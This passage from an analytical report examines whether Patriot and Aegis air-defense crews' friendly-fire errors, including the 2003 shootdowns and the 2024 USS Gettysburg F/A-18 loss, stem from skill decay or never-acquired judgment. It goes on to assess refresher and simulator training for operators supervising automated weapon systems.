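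After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Patriot didn't fire again in that war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

The restriction isn't evidence of what caused the shootdowns, because it would prevent friendly fire whether crews had forgotten their skills, never learned them or trusted the computers too much. It may also have made the skill problem worse. If the Air Force decides whether to fire, crews get less practice at deciding, unless they make that decision in training.

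### Crews who had just been trained

A later test comes closer to separating skill decay from poor initial training. From the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006, one Patriot unit trained on Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), software the Army had developed partly to fix the problems of 2003. The unit then took part in a formal test of the software. The test included a new cell in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, because the Army was coming to accept that two people in a van shouldn't make engagement decisions alone.

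Hawley's team was alarmed by what it saw. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives. In the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent."

These soldiers had spent months preparing for the test, so long disuse can't easily explain how badly they did. Their poor scores at the end of training fit the prediction for skills never learned. The results also show why counting completed training is misleading, since a record of events attended would have made the unit look ready.

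Hawley doesn't say how many errors the crews made or how many chances they had to make them. The crews were learning new software and a new way of sharing decisions, which could cause errors even among skilled people. Some of the trouble was technical, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. Still, the Army's own evaluators reached a similar conclusion, that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

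Hawley reviewed assessments and test reports going back to the mid-1980s and found that many of the same human errors had started to appear before 2003. Evaluators commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, but it mostly didn't. If crews were making these errors in tests all along, a decline in skill isn't needed to explain the errors of 2003.

### What RAND found in simulated battles

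The best numbers on Patriot operators' performance come from a study at RAND, a research institute that often works for the military. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) tested 315 soldiers in simulated air battles, 218 serving in units and 97 from the course for new operators.

The soldiers fought four kinds of battle on a Patriot simulator. In two, they protected a single point or a wider area, one involved a whole battalion, and one mixed several tasks. The researchers scored how well soldiers protected the sites they defended, how many enemy aircraft they destroyed, how efficiently they used missiles and whether they survived. They related these scores to the soldiers' aptitude, experience and recent training.

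Aptitude mattered most. The researchers measured it with the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which recruits take when they enlist. The military groups the scores into categories, and the researchers' model predicted that a soldier in the top category would destroy 53 of 78 hostile aircraft, while one in category IV would destroy 42. Moving up one category helped at least as much as another year of experience or frequent training.

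A later RAND review reproduces the detailed results for 13 combinations of battle and score. In the table, an effect is clear if the estimate is at least twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb.

| Factor | Clearly better performance | Clearly worse performance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher aptitude score | 11 of 13 | 0 |
| Serving in a unit instead of being a student | 7 of 13 | 0 |
| More time as an operator | 3 of 13 | 0 |
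| More frequent simulator training | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

The study didn't retest anyone after a break, so it can't measure skill decay. But the students, whose training was freshest, did not clearly outperform the soldiers in units on any measure and did clearly worse on seven. This hints that time in a unit built these skills at least as fast as it eroded them.

Recent practice also had an inconsistent effect. If skills faded quickly, soldiers who trained often should have had a steadier advantage. However, nobody assigned soldiers to train more or less, so units may have given extra practice to struggling operators, which would hide the benefit of practice.

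The results may also not apply to the kind of error behind the shootdowns, because none of the reported scores counts friendly aircraft shot down. A soldier who fires quickly at everything could do well on hostile kills. Because aptitude is important, a battery's performance can also drop without any soldier forgetting anything, if it is staffed with recruits who score lower on aptitude.

### Did the skill fade, or was it never there?

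One reason to think the crews' skills had faded is that twelve years passed without combat between the Gulf War and 2003. People in the branch also believed that these skills fade. The battalion with the 270-day program called air battle skills "highly perishable," and Hawley and Mares thought it especially important to repeat the basics if soldiers had waited more than a month between school and crew training. The experiments on sonar trainees and military computer users make such fading plausible.

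But the twelve-year gap applies to few individuals. Hawley writes that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. Many operators in 2003 would therefore have had no Gulf War skills to lose. The Patriot force as a whole may well have become less skilled over those years, but if that happened because beginners replaced veterans, the cause was turnover rather than skill decay, and refresher training can't restore what the veterans knew.

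Reports on the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado are consistent with this. FlightGlobal calls the operators "newly trained," and another press account in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced. Neither description proves that the operators lacked judgment, since a new operator may have had an excellent teacher, but people who have just finished training have had little time to forget it.

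The problem seems to have continued after the war. When Graves and colleagues visited Patriot units in the 2010s, they saw only lieutenants in the tactical control officer's seat, with very junior soldiers beside them. New lieutenants took a shorter basic course than the ones for enlisted operators and warrant officers, and only a fraction of it covered Patriot. Warrant officers, who typically already had years of experience, took a 35-week course. So the person who normally decides whether to fire could have the least preparation on the system.

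Even the soldiers who trained new crew members often had little preparation for that role. Most were senior first lieutenants or sergeants, but one was a specialist whose unit chose him partly for his "knack for teaching." These observations date from more than a decade after the shootdowns, so they can't establish who was at the consoles in 2003, but they show that the Army's staffing could still produce crews who had never developed much judgment.

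Both explanations could be partly true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a crew recognizes 40 percent of mislabeled jets when it certifies and 35 percent a year later. Out of 100 mislabeled jets, it would now miss 65, only five of them because its skill had decayed. Refresher training that fully restored the old skill would still leave 60 errors. The 2003 evidence suggests that a low starting level mattered more than any later decline, but the actual figures can't be calculated from it.

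Two errors in 11 engagements are too few for a useful comparison between crews. If each engagement carried the same risk, the true error rate could be from about 2 to 52 percent. Even a complete list of how recently each crew had practiced would probably not reveal a pattern.

More recent accidents haven't supplied the missing evidence. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is poor evidence about missile crews, because reports after the first official statement attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

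To settle the question for 2003, investigators would need four kinds of record for each person involved:

- scores from certification, including any unfamiliar cases with wrong labels
- scores on equally hard cases shortly before the war
- the dates of practice in between, and what it covered
- a log of who held which position, and for how long

The classified reports of the inquiries may contain some of this. But if training consisted mainly of rote drills and left out the system's labeling errors, as the board and Hawley describe, there may be no certification score for the relevant skill. The records could then show that the Army never tested the skill, but not that the crews had lost it.

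## Aegis crews in their first real engagements

As far as the public record shows, most Aegis crews fought well when they first faced Houthi missiles and drones in October 2023, which suggests that years without combat had not ruined their engagement skills. The worst failure came fourteen months later, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets and destroyed one. Navy investigators blamed faulty equipment, too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor command decisions and mistakes by the sailors on watch. Skill decay could explain some of the sailors' mistakes, but the Navy has released no evidence that it does.

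### Carney and the ships that followed

When the destroyer USS Carney came under attack on 19 October 2023, an off-duty radar technician in the sleeping quarters heard an order to clear the outer decks and didn't know what it meant, according to the U.S. Navy. The crew had fought such an attack only in training, but it shot down 19 drones and cruise missiles.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* includes a photograph of Carney's sailors at their consoles during a battle-stations drill on 14 October, five days before the attack. Because the crew had practiced so recently, Carney is a poor test of whether skills survive without practice, though it is a good test of whether they survive without combat.

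When Carney came home, its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that an anti-ship ballistic missile gave the crew nine to 20 seconds from start to finish. In that time, Task & Purpose reports, the crew had to determine whether the missile was incoming and whether the ship could reach it, and then make sure nobody was out on deck. Robertson told Military Times (2024) that the sailors instinctively carried out planned responses. He would have changed little about their training.

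Drones gave crews more time to think. Robertson told CBS News that Carney picked up the first one 60 or 70 miles away, according to ClearanceJobs. At 100 knots, a drone takes at least half an hour to cover that distance.

More than 30 American warships eventually took part in the fighting, a Navy officer told TWZ. Janes reports that they defeated scores of attacks through the end of 2024. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who led a carrier strike group there, drew the same lesson as Robertson, telling Warrior Maven in 2024 that "our training works and our doctrine works." He later oversaw the Gettysburg inquiry, which found training badly lacking.

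The first engagements may have been less polished than later ones. Bryan Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, told Defense News (2024) that ships at first threw the "kitchen sink" at incoming drones and missiles, and later made better use of guns, electronic jamming and cheaper interceptors. Crews may have been learning what they should already have known. But the Navy was also using up expensive missiles faster than it liked, which could alone explain the change. Spending too much to shoot down a drone also isn't evidence that crews had trouble hitting their targets.

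The closest call came on 30 January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reported that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reported that the Gravely's last defense, an automated, radar-guided gun called the Phalanx, destroyed this one seconds before impact.

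Gravely may have failed to stop the missile farther out because the crew reacted too slowly, the radar found the missile late, or an interceptor missed. A defense official told Military Times (2024) that the attack was no more sophisticated than earlier ones, which rules out a harder attack as the explanation, but declined to say why the failure occurred. The incident may therefore be a case of poor crew performance, but nobody outside the Navy can check.

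### What a count of kills leaves out

These successes belong to Aegis as well as to its crews. Robertson himself said that the system did exactly what its designers intended.

The better the automation, the harder it is to judge a crew's skill from a clean record. As a hypothetical example, suppose Aegis would stop 95 percent of incoming weapons with a crew that added nothing, and a skilled crew would catch half of the rest, for a total of 97.5 percent. Against 19 targets, the number Carney shot down on its first night, the skilled crew would have a 62 percent chance of stopping them all, and the crew that added nothing would have a 38 percent chance.

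Carney's crew also had help from ashore. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that the sailors sent data to tactics instructors and Navy analysts on land, who checked in real time how the system was performing and how the crew had set it up. Conditions in the Red Sea affect Aegis so much that it performs differently in the morning and the evening. Adjusting the system for these changes takes skill, and people ashore provided some of it.

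Carney's kill count can't be turned into a success rate without knowing how many targets the crew could have engaged. Robertson thought that the Houthis launched 25 to 35 drones and cruise missiles on the first night, some of them up the Red Sea. Carney shot down 19, but the others may have been out of reach or headed elsewhere.

The Navy publishes no count of the times its crews rightly held fire, and this is the biggest omission from the public record. Shooting down a drone that is flying at a merchant ship takes speed and a practiced routine, but holding fire on a friendly jet that looks hostile on the display takes judgment. A crew that fired at every doubtful track could have an excellent record until one of those tracks was a friendly aircraft.

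Counting friendly aircraft lost is also a poor measure of a crew's judgment, because luck can hide a wrong decision. In February 2024 the crew of the German frigate Hesse, which is not an Aegis ship, couldn't identify an American drone, took it for a threat and fired two missiles at it. Both missed because of a technical error, according to The Maritime Executive.

### How Gettysburg came to fire at two friendly jets

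Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defense for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On 21 December 2024 the group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back. The Navy's 152-page investigation report, released a year later with heavy redactions, is the main source for what followed. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, draws this timeline from it in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*. Times are in GMT, three hours behind local time.

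| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:49 p.m. | Fighters take off to defend the strike group |
| 6:15 p.m. | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16 |
| 6:17 p.m. | The strike aircraft launch |
| 6:21 p.m. | An E-2D radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 8:03 p.m. | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| 9:09 p.m. | Two cruisers each engage an incoming missile |
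| 11:23 p.m. | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 11:24 p.m. | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging and fires an SM-2 |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires a second SM-2 at the other track |

Air Force Times puts the two shots about a minute later. Either way, the crew had a minute or two, several times as long as Carney's crew had against a ballistic missile.

The tracks were two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier. The first had been refueling other aircraft. It was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, and its crew had turned off their electronic warfare equipment for landing. They saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit.

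The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Its pilot had a hand on the ejection handle but decided to wait one more second and lit the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser Gettysburg, gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Gettysburg's own helicopter was trying to land on the ship at the time. Nobody had told its crew about the engagement, and the flash of the first launch washed out their night-vision goggles.

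### What the sailors on watch could and couldn't see

Two ordinary ways of recognizing a friendly jet were unreliable that night, and the sailors on watch didn't know it.

Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Shukla counts an average of 11 failures a day in the ship's log during the week before. The equipment failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reported none of them to the strike group, whose commander required every ship to have working IFF. As the jets returned, a new watch took over. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts.

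Link 16 should have helped, because friendly aircraft use it to broadcast their positions, but it was down from about six until just after nine. Investigators found that its performance had been "noticeably degraded" over the preceding weeks. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let the helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D's radar also had problems.

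TWZ quotes the investigators listing the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the captain's decision, so The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) can't be right that no mechanical failures contributed.

A Navy officer said the fault in how Aegis worked with IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting this and other deficiencies in Aegis. Crews on ships other than Gettysburg had presumably been working with the same fault for months without shooting at a friendly jet. They may have been more skillful, or may never have faced such a bad combination of circumstances.

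Equipment problems don't fully excuse the crew. The investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly, and that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. They also criticized sailors for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

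The crew's beliefs made the data harder to read. Observers on Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, which would mean that any unknown track coming toward the ships was an enemy. The Houthis had also responded sooner than expected, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether their attack had ended.

### A strike group that hardly trained together

The crew might have avoided the mistake if it had known the plan. Gettysburg took no part in planning the attack on Yemen or the air defense that went with it. According to Shukla, the sailors had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters. Late in the evening, commanders switched some of the strike jets to defense. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that he was "surprised" by this and had called his superiors to voice concern.

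The strike group was supposed to spend ten days at sea practicing together before it deployed. The Navy cut this to two because it had too few supply ships on the East Coast to refuel the group. Air Force Times reports that one of the group's officials told investigators the ships had no real opportunity to learn from working together. The group's staff just worked down a list, with no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

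After that, the ships operated separately. Gettysburg was with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group on only 23 percent of the days when the carrier was launching aircraft. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strike.

Those gaps mattered more because Truman controlled the fighters and Gettysburg controlled the missiles, so recognizing a returning fighter depended on people in the two ships talking to each other. Even a cruiser crew that is excellent at tracking and shooting may not know when the carrier's jets are due back.

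### Sorting the causes

The investigators' findings fall roughly into four groups.

| Possible cause | What points to it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faded skill | Certified sailors failed to challenge a bad decision, and investigators judged their proficiency deficient | Scores for the same sailors at certification and in December |
| Team skill never built | Two days of group practice, seven days in 45 together, no part in planning | Scores for the whole group after the two-day exercise |
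| Equipment failure | Faults in IFF and Link 16, and reduced radar coverage | A rerun of the night with working equipment |
| Command decisions | The captain's order to fire, the unreported faults, the missing order to stop | The redacted parts of the report |

The investigators put the most blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," though they found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited what he could do. He had lost track of the situation, and the sailors around him couldn't help him understand it. The strike group's rules allow a subordinate to act unless a superior overrules him, so the captain's superiors could also have prevented the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the group.

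The finding that best supports the skill-decay argument concerns what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up when someone is making a mistake and insisting until they listen. The investigators wrote that sailors across the group failed to give it "as expected, trained on, and certified," according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This is better evidence of skill decay than anything in the public record on the Patriot shootdowns, because it indicates that these sailors had once met a standard for the skill they failed to use.

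That still doesn't show that the skill of challenging a captain had faded. People who know how to do it may keep quiet because the captain is senior, a colleague seems surer, or they are tired at half past two in the morning. Investigators thought fatigue might have played a part. The certification may also have been easy because an instructor was waiting for someone to object.

"Deficient proficiency" has the same ambiguity, since it describes how good the sailors were in December but not whether they had ever been better. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, took the findings to mean that the watch was "not adequately trained or proficient," which sounds more like a skill that some of them never had.

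Teamwork could have decayed during the weeks apart. A senior Navy officer blamed too few chances for "re-integrated" training, a word that implies the ship and the group had worked together before. If the 38 days apart were consecutive, Tatel's average rate for accuracy would predict a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.35 including the disputed initial loss. That rate comes from physical skills, so it is only a rough guide to teamwork, but a loss of that size would be a modest part of the problem. There also can't have been much teamwork to lose after only two days of practice.

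### Whether Gettysburg's crew had fired before

In the Red Sea, Gettysburg's crew was using a newly upgraded system in combat for the first time, according to Haughey (2024) in *Cruiser Crew Using New Systems for First Time Likely Launched 'Friendly Fire'*. Mistakes that crews make while still learning a system can look like skill decay, but they aren't caused by forgetting.

The ship had already fired in combat before it shot at the jets. The two cruisers Shukla describes engaged incoming missiles at 9:09 p.m., and although he doesn't name them, Gettysburg was probably one. Business Insider reports that it had been fending off missiles and drones shortly before it fired at the jets. The crew therefore had combat practice about two hours earlier, but the watch had since changed, so the sailors who fired at the Super Hornets may not have been the ones who got it.

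The crew could also still shoot competently. It found two tracks, announced the engagement, launched two missiles within about a minute, hit one target and narrowly missed the other. But it misidentified the tracks, and nobody stopped the captain. Constant missile-defense rehearsal on a warship may keep procedures fresh that people forget quickly without practice, but it gives crews much less practice in judging unusual cases.

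### Vincennes, where disuse is not the usual explanation

A crew can misidentify an aircraft without having lost any skill. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and some sailors reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The usual explanation, which the Navy's own inquiry supported, is that sailors under stress expected an attack and misread the data to match that expectation.

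TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than Vincennes, with better sensors and much better networking, which made its mistake more puzzling. But this equipment did not correct the crew's expectations. They had been under attack that evening and believed that their own jets were down. Air Force Times reports that investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew of Vincennes misread correct data and Gettysburg's crew trusted incomplete data, but both judged the aircraft by their belief that an enemy was coming.

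Expectation and skill decay can both contribute to the same mistake. A well-practiced operator may be better at resisting a false expectation, perhaps because checking a track's altitude has become a habit. But the mistake alone isn't evidence of decay, since recently trained crews make such mistakes too.

### How much of the argument survives

Hardly any of the Aegis crews in the Red Sea had fired in combat before, yet crews on dozens of ships defeated attack after attack, starting on the first night. Their record refutes the strong version of the skill-decay argument, which holds that a long period without combat is enough to leave crews unable to fight. Much of the credit belongs to automation, but the argument is about crews working with that automation.

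But the attacks these crews coped with were much like the ones they had rehearsed. Janes notes that Aegis crews train for defense against cruise missiles, and Robertson's crew relied on planned responses. All of this is compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which crews keep the skills they drill and may lose, or never acquire, the ones they seldom practice. Those seldom-practiced skills include recognizing a friendly aircraft when the equipment fails to identify it, and refusing to go along with a captain who is about to fire on it.

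The Gettysburg shooting is consistent with the weaker version but doesn't prove it. If 30 ships had each run the same risk of such a shooting, one case would be consistent with a risk of about 0.1 to 17 percent per ship. That range is too wide to show whether ships with less practice were more dangerous. Every crew also arrived with little or no combat experience, so there is no experienced group to compare them with.

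The Navy has the records for a better test. It could compare how long each ship had gone without training with its strike group with how often the ship's crew mislabeled friendly aircraft, including the times when someone caught the mistake before anyone fired. If the weaker version of the claim about skill decay is right, crews with longer gaps should mislabel more aircraft on their first days back, even when the crews started out equally good.

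## Refresher training on simulators and on the crew's own consoles

Refresher training can probably maintain a crew's procedural skills, because people quickly relearn what they once knew. It is much less clear whether it maintains their judgment. Army researchers have developed a promising way to practice judging doubtful tracks, but they asked soldiers whether they felt more skilled and didn't measure whether the soldiers later made better decisions at a real console.

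Crews who rarely engage manually have to rely on practice instead of experience. Gawron (2019) points out in *The Doing* that a soldier may go a whole career without performing some tasks for real and still has to be ready for them.

### What a refresher has to do

What people call a refresher may have any of three purposes, and each needs different training.

| Purpose | Example | What the training needs |
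|---|---|---|
| Restore a lost step | An assistant no longer remembers how to bring a launcher to readiness | A short session on the sequence, with someone to correct mistakes |
| Keep a step from fading | The assistant still knows the sequence but rarely uses it | Brief practice, repeated before the step is lost |
| Teach a case never met | A lieutenant has never seen a friendly jet labeled as a missile | Unfamiliar cases, and someone to explain why an answer was wrong |

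The evidence from 2003 suggests that many Patriot crews most needed practice on new cases, which isn't strictly refresher training.

Restoring a skill can be quick. When Arthur and colleagues brought students back to the oil-rig simulation, both teams and individuals beat their old scores by their third mission, within a single two-hour session.

The students had a guide to the task open on a second monitor throughout, so they weren't working from memory alone. An air-defense crew would lack that help. Graves and colleagues found little space for checklists in a Patriot van, where some operators drew diagrams and wrote notes on their displays with a wax pencil.

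In the same experiment, teams lost far less skill when each member first ran a mission alone. A crew might therefore start a refresher by having everyone spend ten minutes doing all the jobs alone. The experiment measured this benefit only among students.

Trainers can slow skill decay by spreading practice out. Psychologists have long found that people usually remember more from several short sessions than from the same amount of practice in one. Most retention research uses simple material such as word lists and facts, though, and may not apply to an air battle. In an earlier command-and-control experiment, Arthur's group compared practice sessions 23 hours apart with sessions two minutes apart. The spacing made more difference to individuals than to teams of three, so crews may benefit less than the research on individuals suggests.

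Trainers can also have people keep practicing after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. In the tracking experiment in MITRE's review, the benefit of the extra practice had vanished after two years, which is a reason not to rely on it for long gaps. A unit with eight hours of training time might do better to save some of that time for later.

End-of-course scores are a poor guide to choosing a training method. Arthur and colleagues stress that the training that produces the fastest improvement isn't necessarily the best retained. In their experiment, the advantage of starting alone appeared only after the break, so a trainer who compared the teams at the end of the original course would have seen no reason to prefer either order.

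### Simulated air battles

Patriot crews can practice away from their equipment on the Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer, a computer program that simulates air battles. The Army's air-defense school employed two civilians to maintain the trainer's software and write training packages for units.

The Army's more demanding simulation is SPEAR (Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting), which prepares and certifies battalions for their missions. Its staff at Fort Bliss includes retired Patriot warrant officers and sergeants, who run the simulation as contractors, and serving experts from Patriot battalions. Graves and colleagues watched two SPEAR events.

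Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Role players acted as higher headquarters over simulated communications links. Observers sat in the vans, listened to the radio and followed the battle on other terminals. The crews reviewed each battle afterward, and the controllers adjusted later battles to work on the weaknesses they had seen. An event can last up to two weeks, and some include a break in which the unit practices by itself.

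The battles used the terrain, enemy weapons and rules of engagement that each battalion would meet on its deployment. Some included equipment faults or lost communications, and in others the crews worked in protective suits as if under chemical attack. Controllers could also add a surprise at short notice, either at an observer's request or in response to something a crew member had just said on the radio.

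Apart from choosing what to deal with first, crews had to make a real decision only once or twice a day, or in about every other battle. The rest was mostly procedure. When a crew did badly, trainers reran the same battle or a close variation, and the crew tended to repeat the steps until it got them right. Graves and colleagues concluded that the aim was for crews to do the task correctly, not necessarily to understand why it was correct.

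That is still far more practice than a quiet watch provides. A crew that faced one or two decisions a day for ten days would make 10 to 20. On a quiet watch, by the invented figures used earlier, a crew would need about 33 years to meet 10 mislabeled tracks. This comparison overstates SPEAR's advantage, because many of its decisions don't involve a wrong label. But even a handful of mislabeled tracks in two weeks would be more than most crews could expect to see in a decade on watch.

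### Whether a simulator can train the extreme cases

Hawley's main objection to simulators is that they have trouble reproducing extreme situations. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, give three reasons, which they take from the systems researcher Jens Rasmussen:

- Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about.
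- Engineers may foresee a fault without knowing how the system will behave when it happens.
- Once a rare event becomes part of the training program, repetition makes it routine.

Ignorance of the fault doesn't excuse the Army's training before 2003, since its own tests had already revealed the labeling errors.

Hawley reports that training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and that instructors teach operators to query the system to check its labels. Crews still make errors in software tests when events don't follow the script, which fits Rasmussen's point about repetition. They may have learned to recognize the accidents of 2003 without learning how to question a label in an unfamiliar situation.

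Hawley and colleagues support the Defense Science Board's call for surprises in training, but warn that adding the surprises of 2003 isn't enough, because those were only examples of what can go wrong. They also estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because people recognize it and start to play it like a game. A ten-day event with three or four battles a day would need 10 to 14 scenarios to stay within that limit. The figure is a rule of thumb, but if it is roughly right, rerunning a failed battle is probably a poor way to teach judgment. Trainers could get more out of a rerun by changing the correct answer, so that a track that was a missile in the morning is a friendly jet in the afternoon.

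SPEAR's controllers can easily do this because they can change a battle while it is running. Hawley's objection therefore applies most strongly to faults nobody has discovered. For known but rare errors, the obstacle is how trainers use the simulator.

Trainers also have to decide how often the computers should be wrong in a drill. If half the labels are false, a crew may learn to doubt every label and hesitate when a real missile arrives. Graves and colleagues point out that letting through a weapon of mass destruction could kill far more people than a friendly-fire error. Hawley and colleagues want operators to avoid both blind faith and general mistrust. They cite research in which people coped with imperfect automation when they were told beforehand what kinds of errors to expect and why. But they aren't sure that even well-prepared operators can adjust their trust to each situation during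 an air battle.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The training that Graves and colleagues saw rarely required real decisions, so they built a program made up almost entirely of them. They asked 26 people with Patriot experience which situations force a crew to think, and settled on nine. These include a misclassified track and an order to engage a track when friendly and enemy aircraft have merged on the display.

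The program runs on a laptop and describes a fictional war in the southeastern United States, so it needs no classified information. A soldier works through each problem as follows:

1. The screen shows a series of still pictures of a radar display.
2. A single page sets out the relevant facts about the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the crew's own forces and the time available.
3. The soldier chooses a response, or ranks several, and marks the facts that mattered most.
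4. The program compares these answers with those agreed by a panel of four Patriot specialists.

In the easiest of the five modules, a recording explains the specialists' reasoning after every decision. In the hardest, soldiers make several decisions before they get direct feedback. A bad choice there can lead to disaster in the story, after which they may reconsider.

Graves and colleagues tried the program on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg, who spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on it. Thirteen were tactical control assistants and four were warrant officers. No lieutenants took part, although a lieutenant often decides whether to fire.

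The soldiers scored an average of 76 percent on the beginners' module, 64 percent on the next and between 42 and 53 percent on the three advanced ones. These scores can't show whether anyone learned, because the problems got harder and the program gave less help as it went on. Measuring learning would have required equally hard problems before and after the training.

The evidence of improvement comes instead from 18 soldiers' ratings of their own ability in 11 skills, on a scale from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others). The table shows five of the skills.

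| Skill | Before | After | Gain | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Anticipating what a track or hostile formation intends | 4.44 | 5.22 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Anticipating that a track will separate | 4.72 | 5.22 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Countering a wrongly classified track | 3.72 | 4.33 | 0.61 | No, narrowly |
| Anticipating jamming | 4.56 | 5.06 | 0.50 | No |

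The main result, significant gains in six of the 11 areas, exaggerates the differences between skills. Ratings rose in all 11 areas, by between half a point and one point. The gain in anticipating separations was significant, but the larger gain in countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill closest to the errors of 2003, was not. Testing 11 skills also makes it more likely that some gains will appear significant by chance, and none would be significant under a strict correction for this.

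A more basic problem is that the soldiers appear to have given both ratings after the session, so the "before" score was how good they remembered being. The study also had no comparison group that spent two hours on something else. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether anyone made better decisions on the job, and that finding out would require following soldiers for longer.

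The soldiers' answers about their earlier training are another reason not to rely on opinion. Fourteen of the 20 said this training had often or always required them to analyze information to counter misclassified tracks. But the researchers had rarely seen crews do this when they watched Patriot units train. The soldiers at Fort Bragg may have had better training than those units, or they may have counted a memorized procedure as analysis.

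A soldier's score on the program also measures only agreement with the panel. Patriot specialists sometimes disagree about the best response, and some soldiers said that their own battery's procedures called for a different response from the panel's. Two became visibly frustrated when the panel gave a swarm of attack drones a much higher priority than they had.

These disputes may be the most useful part, because a crew that argues about whether a track is a missile is practicing judgment that a launch drill leaves out. Two warrant officers who worked through the problems together ended up discussing both the situations and the panel's reasoning.

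### Realistic equipment and realistic decisions

Graves and colleagues concluded that training for judgment may not need to imitate Patriot closely. Eighteen of their 20 soldiers called the scenarios realistic, even though the scenarios used still pictures. The conclusion is plausible, but it also rests on opinion, because nobody trained one group on the laptop and another on a more lifelike simulator and then tested both in a Patriot van.

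A simulator can be realistic by looking and responding like the real equipment, or by presenting the same choice, evidence and pressure that a crew would face in a real engagement. An exact copy of a Patriot van gives a crew no practice at doubting a track's label if it shows only obvious missiles. A drawing on paper could give that practice if it showed a track moving too slowly for the type of missile it was labeled as.

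The equipment clearly matters for bringing launchers to readiness, since the skill consists of using those controls in that order. It also matters more for judging tracks than the laptop's design implies, because the decision involves using some of the equipment's features. The laptop program puts all the facts on one page, whereas a Patriot operator has to look for them behind various switches and tabs. The airline pilots in the 747 simulator nearly always noticed a fault but often failed to check a second instrument. The laptop does that check for the soldier, who could therefore do well on it and still not think to look up a track's speed in the van.

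The program also leaves out time pressure, because its designers wanted soldiers to learn to reason well before they had to do it quickly. That makes sense for beginners, but a crew with ten seconds to decide also needs to have practiced with a time limit.

The loss of the F/A-18 shows another limit of simple trainers. The tactical director needed to know that in automatic mode a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. A trainer built from still pictures teaches this only if its writers think to include it, but a simulator that runs on Patriot's own rules would show it whenever someone gave the wrong order.

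Graves and colleagues see the laptop as preparation for SPEAR, which seems to be its best use. Soldiers could first learn which facts to look for, without having to operate the equipment, and then practice finding them during a simulated battle.

### Seven proposals for training supervisors

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) studied the job of supervising the system in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators, observed nine training sessions and reviews, and asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst.

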